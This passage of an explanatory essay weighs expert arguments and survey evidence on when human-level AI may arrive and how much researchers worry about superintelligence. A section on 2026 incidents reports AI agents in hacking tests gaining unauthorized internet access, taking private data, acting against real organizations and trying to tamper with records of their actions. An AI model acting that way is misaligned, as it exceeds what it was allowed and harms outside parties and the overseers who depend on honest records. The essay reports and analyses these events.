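One objection is that invented probabilities prove little, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to put a number on catastrophe. The example supports them. If the chance that an unprepared world dies is 0.1% instead of 10%, starting now saves 1.2 million lives on average, and the near-term harm ranks higher. Anyone can get the ranking they like by choosing the inputs, so the arithmetic can't show that superintelligence belongs at the top or the bottom. On the broad reading of Mitchell's sentence, where the list is about what to work on now, anyone who ranks superintelligence low must also justify assuming that some probability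 is small, that the research will be quick, or that it won't help.

Another objection is that tiny chances of vast harm can justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but if his victim multiplies the deaths by their probability, the stranger can always name a number big enough to make paying look sensible. Readers of the Slate Star Codex post raised this objection. Others replied that the chance of an AI catastrophe isn't tiny, and that the AI problem would stay solved once it was solved, whereas a mugger can come back.

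The reply about probability is the more important one, and the figures that people in the dispute actually use show why.

According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun has compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of an asteroid strike, which the physicist Max Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Tegmark put the risk from AI above 10%. With eight billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance of extinction means an average of 80 deaths, which ranks the risk low. At 10%, the average is 800 million deaths, enough to rank it high. The mugging objection applies to arguments that multiply a tiny probability by all the generations that might ever live, but the worked example includes only people alive today.

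LeCun also gave The Hub the best of the three answers, which is that early work on unknown machines may be useless. He said nobody has invented the design that will lead to human-level AI, so asking for it to be safe now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. In the worked example, the research takes fifteen years and the warning comes only five years ahead, so people would have to do the first ten years of research without knowing the design.

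Some preparation, such as international agreements and rules for inspecting laboratories, depends less on how the AI is designed. The turbojet comparison also assumes that engineers can learn from failures. LeCun expects this to be true of AI, because people will start with systems considerably less intelligent than themselves, run them in a closed environment, and improve them step by step. If he is right, the harm isn't irreversible and the case for hurrying is weak. His opponents fear that a system might behave well until it is too capable to stop, or that the steps might come too fast for anyone to learn from them.

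### The 2023 Munk Debate

Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto on June 22, 2023, on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Russell had debated Mitchell on a similar motion in 2021 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates*, 2021).

In interviews with The Hub before the debate, Tegmark described three routes to disaster. A machine might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human goals, or a malicious person might order a perfectly obedient machine to kill people. He thought people overlooked the third route, competition, which could lead to disaster even if every machine obeyed. Companies with AI chief executives would beat companies without them, and armies and governments would face the same pressure, until people were no longer in control or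 needed.

Mitchell answered that AI systems have no desires of their own and that society's many layers of institutions protect it from sudden shocks. The only scenario she found plausible was a bad actor using AI, but she doubted that AI would give such a person a uniquely powerful weapon. She also complained about a report that GPT-4 had hired a human worker and lied to him, saying that a person had guided the model with prompts and carried out the steps.

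LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible, but said engineers would make it safe, and that if they couldn't, "we're just not going to build it." As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered car, which people seriously considered in the 1950s but abandoned as too dangerous. His argument didn't depend on superintelligence being far off.

Audience support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterward, and opposition rose from 33% to 36%, so Mitchell and LeCun won under the series' rule that the side that gains votes wins. The result is weak evidence of persuasion because, von Wendt reports, the voting system failed at the end and the organizers collected the final votes by email, and nobody has said how many people replied. Almost two thirds of those who voted still saw an existential threat, but the vote didn't measure how they ranked it against other worries.

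Von Wendt reported that Bengio had put the existential risk at 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

### Why some of them no longer call it distant

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He estimated a greater than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

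Hubinger and Coxon both feared a superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. Hubinger called the risk from today's models low. According to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, Coxon told CNN that today's models posed no risk of extinction because they weren't intelligent enough to outsmart people on that scale.

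The next day, a BBC presenter asked Hinton about the 10% figure. He said it seemed "not an unreasonable estimate," but that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) quotes him as saying that he once thought the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

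These estimates aren't independent. Hinton was responding to a number someone had put to him, and Coxon and Hubinger were colleagues. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, suspected some of the messaging was marketing before the companies sold shares to the public. Coxon denied that it was a stunt. The people closest to the technology may know more than outsiders, but people who take superintelligence seriously are also more likely to work on it.

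Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more useful than his percentage. It suggests that preparing for superintelligence will take a long time, as Dafoe and Russell feared. But a skeptic could answer that years of early research have produced no plan because, as LeCun said, nobody can make a machine safe before it has been invented.

Two events count against LeCun's assurance that people won't build what they can't make safe. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would take over. In July more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, so they evidently didn't expect the companies to stop by themselves.

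Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that the expected date of superintelligence has moved closer, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Hinton and Bengio are coauthors, as is Horvitz, who in 2015 urged his colleagues to concentrate on nearer problems. An intelligence explosion, as the paper defines it, would compress years of AI progress into months or less through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research.

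Whether this loop accelerates depends on *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles once. After full automation, more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If *r* is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI software would be improving ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

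Other constraints may well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The estimates of *r* rest on limited data. If experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't cause an explosion. A big training run can also take three months or more, regardless of the researchers' skill. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that productivity gains haven't yet reached the necessary threshold, but they think newer systems are getting close. By Anthropic's own count, AI did 26% of the company's research work in August 2026 with people supervising only in broad terms, up from 1% in March.

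The argument from lead time depends as much on how quickly superintelligence develops as on when it arrives. The worked example assumed five years' warning, but an intelligence explosion could cut that to months. Any safety research that takes longer would then have to be finished, or nearly finished, before the explosion began.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Chan and colleagues write that OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents exercises to complete in isolation from one another. The agents instead coordinated, gained internet access without permission, took private information from Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

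Anthropic (2026) then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left the models connected. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. One Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions.

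Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, thinks talk of rogue machines distracts from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering that could have prevented the incident. She says it suits the company to credit its models with autonomy and intent they don't have. Some evidence supports her. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

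Careless testing let the agents reach outside targets, but it doesn't fully explain why they attacked them. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the worst case. The model hardly changed its behavior when researchers made it clearer that the target was real, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty setup. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI likewise concluded that its incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

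The incidents are near-term worries because existing systems caused them. Whether they are also early signs of losing control depends on the incident. Anthropic found no coordination between its models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The OpenAI agents did coordinate and try to alter the records, but they were pursuing an exercise that people had set them, and OpenAI was able to stop them. The incidents are decent evidence for the premise that capable systems pursue goals in ways their makers didn't intend, and much weaker evidence that a future system would try to take power.

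The trend is also unclear. In a simulated version of Anthropic's worst case, the original model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the test can't show what they would do to a real target.

Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) suggests that the market may limit the danger, because nobody will want to use agents that decide on their own to hack other companies. But it also says that models may stay just reliable enough for companies to keep making them more powerful.

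Hinton compared the summer's incidents to the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He said in November that AI's Chernobyl could come this year or next, as a worldwide power cut or an attack that brings down payment systems for a week. He thinks humanity would recover and the shock might finally bring world leaders to their senses.

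## When AI researchers expect human-level AI

Geoffrey Hinton now thinks the danger may be ten years away or less, while Melanie Mitchell put human-level AI "many decades, if not centuries" off. Neither speaks for AI researchers in general, so several groups have surveyed researchers since 2012 about when they expect such AI. The results seem to conflict. In Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll, 92.5% of respondents said superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast put the chance of human-level AI by 2042 at 50%.

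Most of that conflict comes from differences in the questions asked. There is a bigger conflict within the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers gave dates more than fifty years apart in response to two nearly identical questions.

### Who answered, and what they answered

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Respondents estimated by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human." They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never."

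Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, which awards the title for long and important contributions. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" The fellows apparently chose from four answers: in the next 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never.

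AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and on six venues since. Its main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), strictly defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks another group about full automation of labor, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

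Grace leads the series, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the first three rounds. In 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The latest round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's dates for that round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. Its HLMI dates for earlier rounds match those of Grace and colleagues, except that it gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.

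The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the newest survey in the table, of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

| When | Who answered | Event | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 of 549 people in four groups (31%) | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical human | 50% chance by 2040 (median) | Müller and Bostrom |
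| March 2016 | 80 of 193 AAAI fellows (41%) | Superintelligence | Within 10 years: 0%; 10–25 years: 7.5%; more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | 352 published researchers | HLMI; full automation of labor | 50% chance by 2061; by 2136 | Grace and colleagues |
| 2022 | 738 published researchers | The same | 2060; 2164 | Grace and colleagues |
| October 2023 | 2,778 published researchers (15%) | The same | 2047; 2116 | Grace and colleagues |
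| December 2024 | 1,580 published researchers (10% of those invited replied) | The same | 2042; 2098 | Portfolio |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI, for non-physical work only | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 (medians) | Forecasting Research Institute |

Müller and Bostrom's 2040 looks almost the same as the 2042 from December 2024, but their machine had a much lower bar to clear.

Their result also depends on who replied. People from the AGI conferences had the highest response rate, 65%, and made up 42% of all respondents. Their median estimate was 2040, compared with 2048 for attendees of the philosophy conference and 2050 for both the most cited authors and the Greek researchers. So the people most committed to building general AI expected it only about a decade earlier than the others.

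The average for the whole sample was 2081, 41 years later than the median. The median is the better summary here because very late answers affect it less. Answers could not be earlier than 2012, but they had no upper limit. A single answer of 5000 would raise the average of 170 people by about 17 years and hardly change the median.

### What Etzioni's categories hide

In March 2016, a researcher who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have had to choose "more than 25 years," the same answer as a colleague who expected it in 2100 or the year 3000. Russell also chose this answer, despite his worries.

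Her answer would also fit the results of aRsurvey that at first seems to contradict it. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that human-level machines exist and to say how soon machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Somebody who accepted all the medians would expect human-level AI around 2040 and superintelligence probably between 2042 and 2070, and would have been among the 67.5% in Etzioni's poll.

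Forcing people to choose one period also hides how unsure they are. A fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 and an even chance by 2050 would reasonably have ticked "more than 25 years." Yet in the worked example about lead time, a 30% chance within 25 years was enough to put superintelligence at the top of the list.

Only 6 of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's poll chose a period within 25 years, so in 2016 very few senior researchers thought superintelligence was likely to come that soon. This supports a mild version of Mitchell's claim that superintelligence is far off. It doesn't support "centuries," because a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 would have given the same answer as one who thought it was centuries away.

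In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of human-level AI (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty years. If there is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, these figures imply at least a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2077. The chance could be higher because HLMI might arrive after 2047 and still lead to superintelligence by 2077. The median respondent also thought an intelligence explosion was about as likely as not, meaning that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

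### How AI Impacts gets a single year

Headlines tend to present the AI Impacts date as the year when most researchers expect human-level AI. It is actually the result of a calculation:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to those three points, using a gamma distribution, a standard shape for waiting times that can have a long tail.
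3. It averages everyone's curves.
4. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

If *F<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI arriving by year *t*, then for *N* respondents the average is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 35% and 20%. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the headline date, even though two of the three think HLMI probably won't have arrived by then.

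The way survey answers are combined can change the forecast a good deal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, gives a median of 100 years until an even chance of full automation, or 2116. Averaging the curves from the same round gives 2136. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts finds that using medians instead of averages changes the results a lot, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. It is much more confident that reports should show the range of individual answers, because a single year hides how widely researchers disagree.

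Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asks half its respondents to name the year by which an event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. It asks the rest how likely the event is to happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. A person with a clear forecast would give equivalent answers to both. In the 2023 survey, the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2040 among people who named years and 2057 among people who gave probabilities.

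The difference between, say, 2042 and 2050 is therefore little reason for comfort or alarm. But the shift toward earlier dates from the 2022 survey to the 2023 one looks real, because even the wording that produced later dates in 2023 gave a wait shorter than 37 years, the combined result for both wordings in 2022.

### Why full automation comes so much later

The gap between HLMI and full automation is larger still. In the four rounds, researchers expected full automation 75, 104, 69 and 56 years after HLMI. These gaps make little sense if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do all the tasks of a surgeon or a plumber. Full automation should then come no later than HLMI.

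AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of researchers. Slow adoption can't explain it either, at least if respondents read the instructions, which limit both questions to feasibility. The questions exclude delays that Narayanan and Kapoor might expect, such as hospitals keeping human surgeons for decades after a machine could replace them.

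Mitchell's point that a job is more than a bundle of tasks, because the worker has to fit them together, doesn't seem enough to justify a gap of more than fifty years. Fitting tasks together is arguably another task, so "every task" would already include it.

Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Respondents are told to assume that science will continue without major disruption only in the HLMI question. And before giving a date for full automation, they forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for that.

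Those preliminary questions might well have a large effect. "Every task" is abstract, and it is easy to imagine a sufficiently clever machine doing it all, but a person who has just imagined a robot delivering a baby or rewiring an old house has specific obstacles in mind. If this is right, the full-automation answers may be more thoughtful. The predicted dates may also be too late, because respondents have just spent several minutes on the hardest cases they could think of.

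Many researchers seem to settle on a date for human-level AI only when a survey asks for one, and their answer depends on how the survey frames the question.

The surveys can therefore be cited both for and against the claim that most experts agree with Mitchell. The 2016 and 2022 dates for full automation were more than a century away, which fits her 2019 estimate well, but the dates for HLMI were about four decades away, which fits only its lower end. By December 2024, full automation was still 74 years off, but HLMI was only 18.

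However researchers interpret the two questions, they now expect both milestones sooner. Between 2022 and 2024, the expected date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier and the date for full automation 66 years earlier.

AI Impacts has also estimated timelines indirectly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area has covered since they began working in it. If somebody says 40% in ten years, the remaining 60% would take another fifteen at the same pace. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI and far below the 93-year forecast for full automation. This may be too long, because the method assumes a constant pace, and 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, while only 17% thought it had been faster in the first. It may also be too short, because researchers judge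 only their own areas, and every area could reach human level separately before one machine can do everything.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI in more detail than most surveys do. A commercial AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and it must cost at most five times as much to run as human labor. In some ways this standard is easier to meet than HLMI, because the system doesn't have to do physical work and can cost more than a person.

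The panel still gave a later date. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and expected it in 2050 if it comes, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Putting it back in gives a rough overall forecast:

| By year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
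|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the chance reaches 50% around 2057, fifteen years after the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This is approximate because the calculation multiplies medians that may come from different people.

The panelists were asked whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not whether it would exist. A panelist who thinks that AGI will arrive in 2035 but that her colleagues will argue about it until 2045 should answer 2045. This kind of question lets the institute settle a forecast without an objective test for AGI, but the results are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one such result as the probability of a "rapid" progress scenario by 2030. After a critic objected, the institute reworded it to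 say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge that scenario the closest match.

The same panel gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. When the institute asked how much AI would matter by 2040, experts gave a 35% probability, the highest for any single level, to AI being a technology of the century, like electricity. But they also gave a combined 35% to the two levels above that, which put AI on a par with agriculture or the rise of humans.

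### "Never," and doubts about current methods

A quarter of Etzioni's respondents, 20 people, said superintelligence would never come. That is the best survey evidence that some senior AI researchers accept arguments like Landgrebe and Smith's, although the poll didn't ask for reasons. Some of the 20 may have thought that human-level AI was possible but superintelligence wasn't.

Other surveys give very different shares. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the founding of AI as a field, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence." That is a demanding standard, since "every other aspect" might include emotions or consciousness. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, where the machine only had to do most jobs, the share depended on the probability in the question:

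| Chance that the machine exists | Respondents who said it would never be that high |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 of 170 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 7 of 170 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 28 of 170 (16.5%) |

Respondents who answered "never" when asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 90% likely may only have meant that they would always have doubts. Anyone who thought it impossible should also have answered "never" for a 10% likelihood, and just two people did. Yet almost 18% of respondents to an earlier question in the same survey agreed that no method would ever contribute to such a machine. These results are hard to reconcile unless many of these people skipped the questions about dates or meant that no single method would be enough. The share who thought human-level AI impossible was between about 1% and 18%, depending on which answer one uses.

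Doubt about the current approach is much more common than the belief that human-level AI is impossible. For the AAAI's 2025 panel on the future of AI research, 475 people answered a questionnaire, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Mitchell and Yann LeCun could both cite this result, but it does not indicate when AGI might arrive.

Researchers can think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and still expect it soon. In a small online poll of 103 researchers by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026, 52% thought AGI needed such a breakthrough, while 66% thought it already existed or would exist within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

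Researchers also have a mixed record of picking the methods that will matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked people which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48%, followed by neural networks with 40%, faster hardware with 37% and large datasets with 36%. Today's language models depend mainly on the last three. Neural networks may still not lead to AGI, but most of these respondents didn't pick the approach that would soon dominate their field.

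### How good the forecasts are

Expert forecasts of human-level AI have a poor reputation. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions tend to fall about 25 years in the future, whenever someone makes them. If that were still true, we could learn nothing about AI from the forecasts, because the predicted date would move one year later every year.

The AI Impacts surveys don't follow this pattern. The forecast wait for HLMI was 45 years in 2016, about 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so it shrank by 27 years over eight calendar years. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, around the release of ChatGPT, when the forecast date moved thirteen years earlier. Researchers do revise their forecasts in response to events, but the size of this shift suggests they hadn't expected this one.

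Older polls suggest that the field was never uniformly as optimistic as Herbert Simon. Around 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's summary, 1% said 10 years, 17% said 20, 19% said 50 and 25% said more than 50. Those who said 20 years were badly wrong, but the largest group chose the longest option and did much better than the famous optimists whom Mitchell quotes.

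Experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2009, 21 participants at an AGI conference estimated when a machine would have an even chance of passing a school exam for nine-year-olds. Their median answer was 2030, but language models were passing much harder exams by 2023. The participants wanted to build general AI, so pessimism about the field is unlikely to explain their mistake.

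Forecasts about single tasks are easier to check than forecasts about AGI, and they too are sometimes too early and sometimes too late. AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 18 tasks in 2016 and 2023, and the 2023 group gave later dates for 15 of them. It had kept every task on the list, including any it thought AI could already do, so some respondents may have been predicting things that had already happened. In 2023 researchers gave all but six of 39 tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, and one of the six was proving publishable mathematical theorems. Less than three years later, an AI model solved Erdős's unit distance problem. That is much more than most respondents seem to have expected so soon, though one result doesn't show that AI can do this routinely.

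In a recent Forecasting Research Institute survey, AI nearly reached the level experts predicted for the end of 2026 while the survey was still open. The forecast used a measure from the research group METR, which tracks the length of software tasks AI systems can complete, in hours of skilled human work. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best system could handle 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which scored 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record had made 84% of the rise that experts expected over more than eight months in 18 days.

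The evidence so far doesn't show that people who expect AGI soon are better judges of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups predicted AI's progress during 2025 about equally well, and the slight lead of the group with later dates was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what will follow those scores.

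Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting. They know the technology well, but the date of full automation also depends on investment, chip supply, politics and war. AI Impacts recommends treating the survey answers as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because governments and companies have to act on some guess about the future.

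#### Who is missing

The AI Impacts samples probably contain too few people from the companies that build the most capable systems. According to Portfolio, those companies have published less at the conferences the survey recruits from, so their staff are less likely to be invited.

Their absence could make the dates later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. These comparisons are not with academic AI researchers, so they can't show how much a better sample would change the dates. As with Coxon and Hubinger, high expectations of AI may have drawn these people to the job.

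Smaller imbalances in who responded partly cancel out. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI earlier than others, and in 2023 they were 16% less likely to respond than average. Women were about a third less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up around a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted. There is a larger dispute over whether people who worry about AI are more likely to take the survey, but it mostly concerns the answers about risk.

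#### How old the answers are

Researchers gave the 2042 date in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it 21 months later. The journal version of the 2023 survey appeared two years after researchers filled it in. These delays matter because forecasts in this field can change quickly. The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a shorter period than either delay.

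The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in the spring of 2026, gave a later date than the researchers surveyed in 2024. Because the panel consisted of different people answering a different question, the two surveys don't show whether researchers have become more or less cautious since 2024. The 2024 respondents might give an earlier date today, after two more years of rapid progress.

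## What AI researchers say worries them most

A forecast of when human-level AI will arrive doesn't show how much the forecaster worries about it, as Stuart Russell pointed out in his reply to Etzioni. Two large 2024 surveys about AI worries give more direct evidence of whether researchers share Mitchell's ranking. In one, about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. In the other, half the researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

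### One worry each

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related sections of an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited 99,516 of them at random. The survey ran for a month in the summer of 2024, and a first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came out the following March.

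The analysis covers 4,260 people in at least 92 countries, 77% of them at universities or research organizations. The group is more mixed than the AI Impacts respondents, who have all published at leading AI venues. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it.

The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. Software for sorting the answers by topic didn't help, so the team sorted them by hand. Karanam, the main coder, describes spending a summer reading thousands of answers in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team settled on 51 labels and gave each answer up to three.

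No single worry dominated. Malicious use of AI ranked first with 10.6%, followed by misuse with 9.9%, misinformation with 8.8% and the effect on jobs with 7.1%. Existential risk ranked sixteenth with 3.4%, behind hype, bias and privacy. That ranking is consistent with Mitchell's view that superintelligence should be far down the list.

The answers fit less well with Mitchell's view of which worries should rank highest. The label for AI's errors and unreliability, the closest to her worry about brittle machines, got 4.0%, barely more than existential risk. Overuse and uncritical use, which include trusting a weak machine too much, got 3.3% and 3.0%. More researchers worried about what people would do with AI that works. One respondent came close to Mitchell's position, writing of a fear of people's selfish use of far more "stupid" AI rather than of a rogue superintelligence. The coders filed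 that answer under malicious use.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. The great majority of those who expect AGI therefore named some other worry, and few of them can have done so because they think AGI is impossible, although some may think it is a long way off.

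Only 9% of the respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a survey of the British public. Given a list of possible harms, they picked the same top three as the public had: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

### How 3% can become 12%

The "existential risk" label is narrow, and several other labels cover worries about advanced AI. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, safety 1.6% and disempowerment 1.0%. With existential risk, these labels total 12.0%.

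That is an upper limit, because one answer could carry several labels. For example, an answer saying that an AI nobody can control will wipe people out might be labeled both "existential risk" and "alignment and control." The percentages for the whole survey add up to about 137%, so the average answer had roughly 1.4 labels. The lower limit is 4.0%, the share if every answer with one of the other four labels was also labeled "alignment and control."

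At 12%, worries about advanced AI would outrank every single label in the survey. But it would be unfair to combine these labels and leave everyone else's worries split up. Here is what happens when related labels are combined throughout:

| Kind of worry | Labels combined | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| How people use AI | Malicious use, misuse, overuse, uncritical use | 26.8% |
| False or manipulative content | Misinformation, manipulation, slop, fraud, trouble telling AI from humans | 13.4% |
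| Corporate power and unequal gains | Power concentration, inequality, profit motives, tech companies | 13.0% |
| People misunderstanding AI | Public understanding, hype, expert understanding, treating AI as human | 12.6% |
| Advanced AI and loss of control | Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, disempowerment | 12.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues defined only the first of these groups. They report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of its four labels, slightly less than the sum of the four percentages because some answers had more than one label. The other groups would also shrink if counted this way, and someone else might group the labels differently. On this grouping, worries about advanced AI are about as common as worries about corporate power or false content, and roughly half as common as worries about use. That is still a low ranking, but much higher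 than a reader would infer from the 3% figure.

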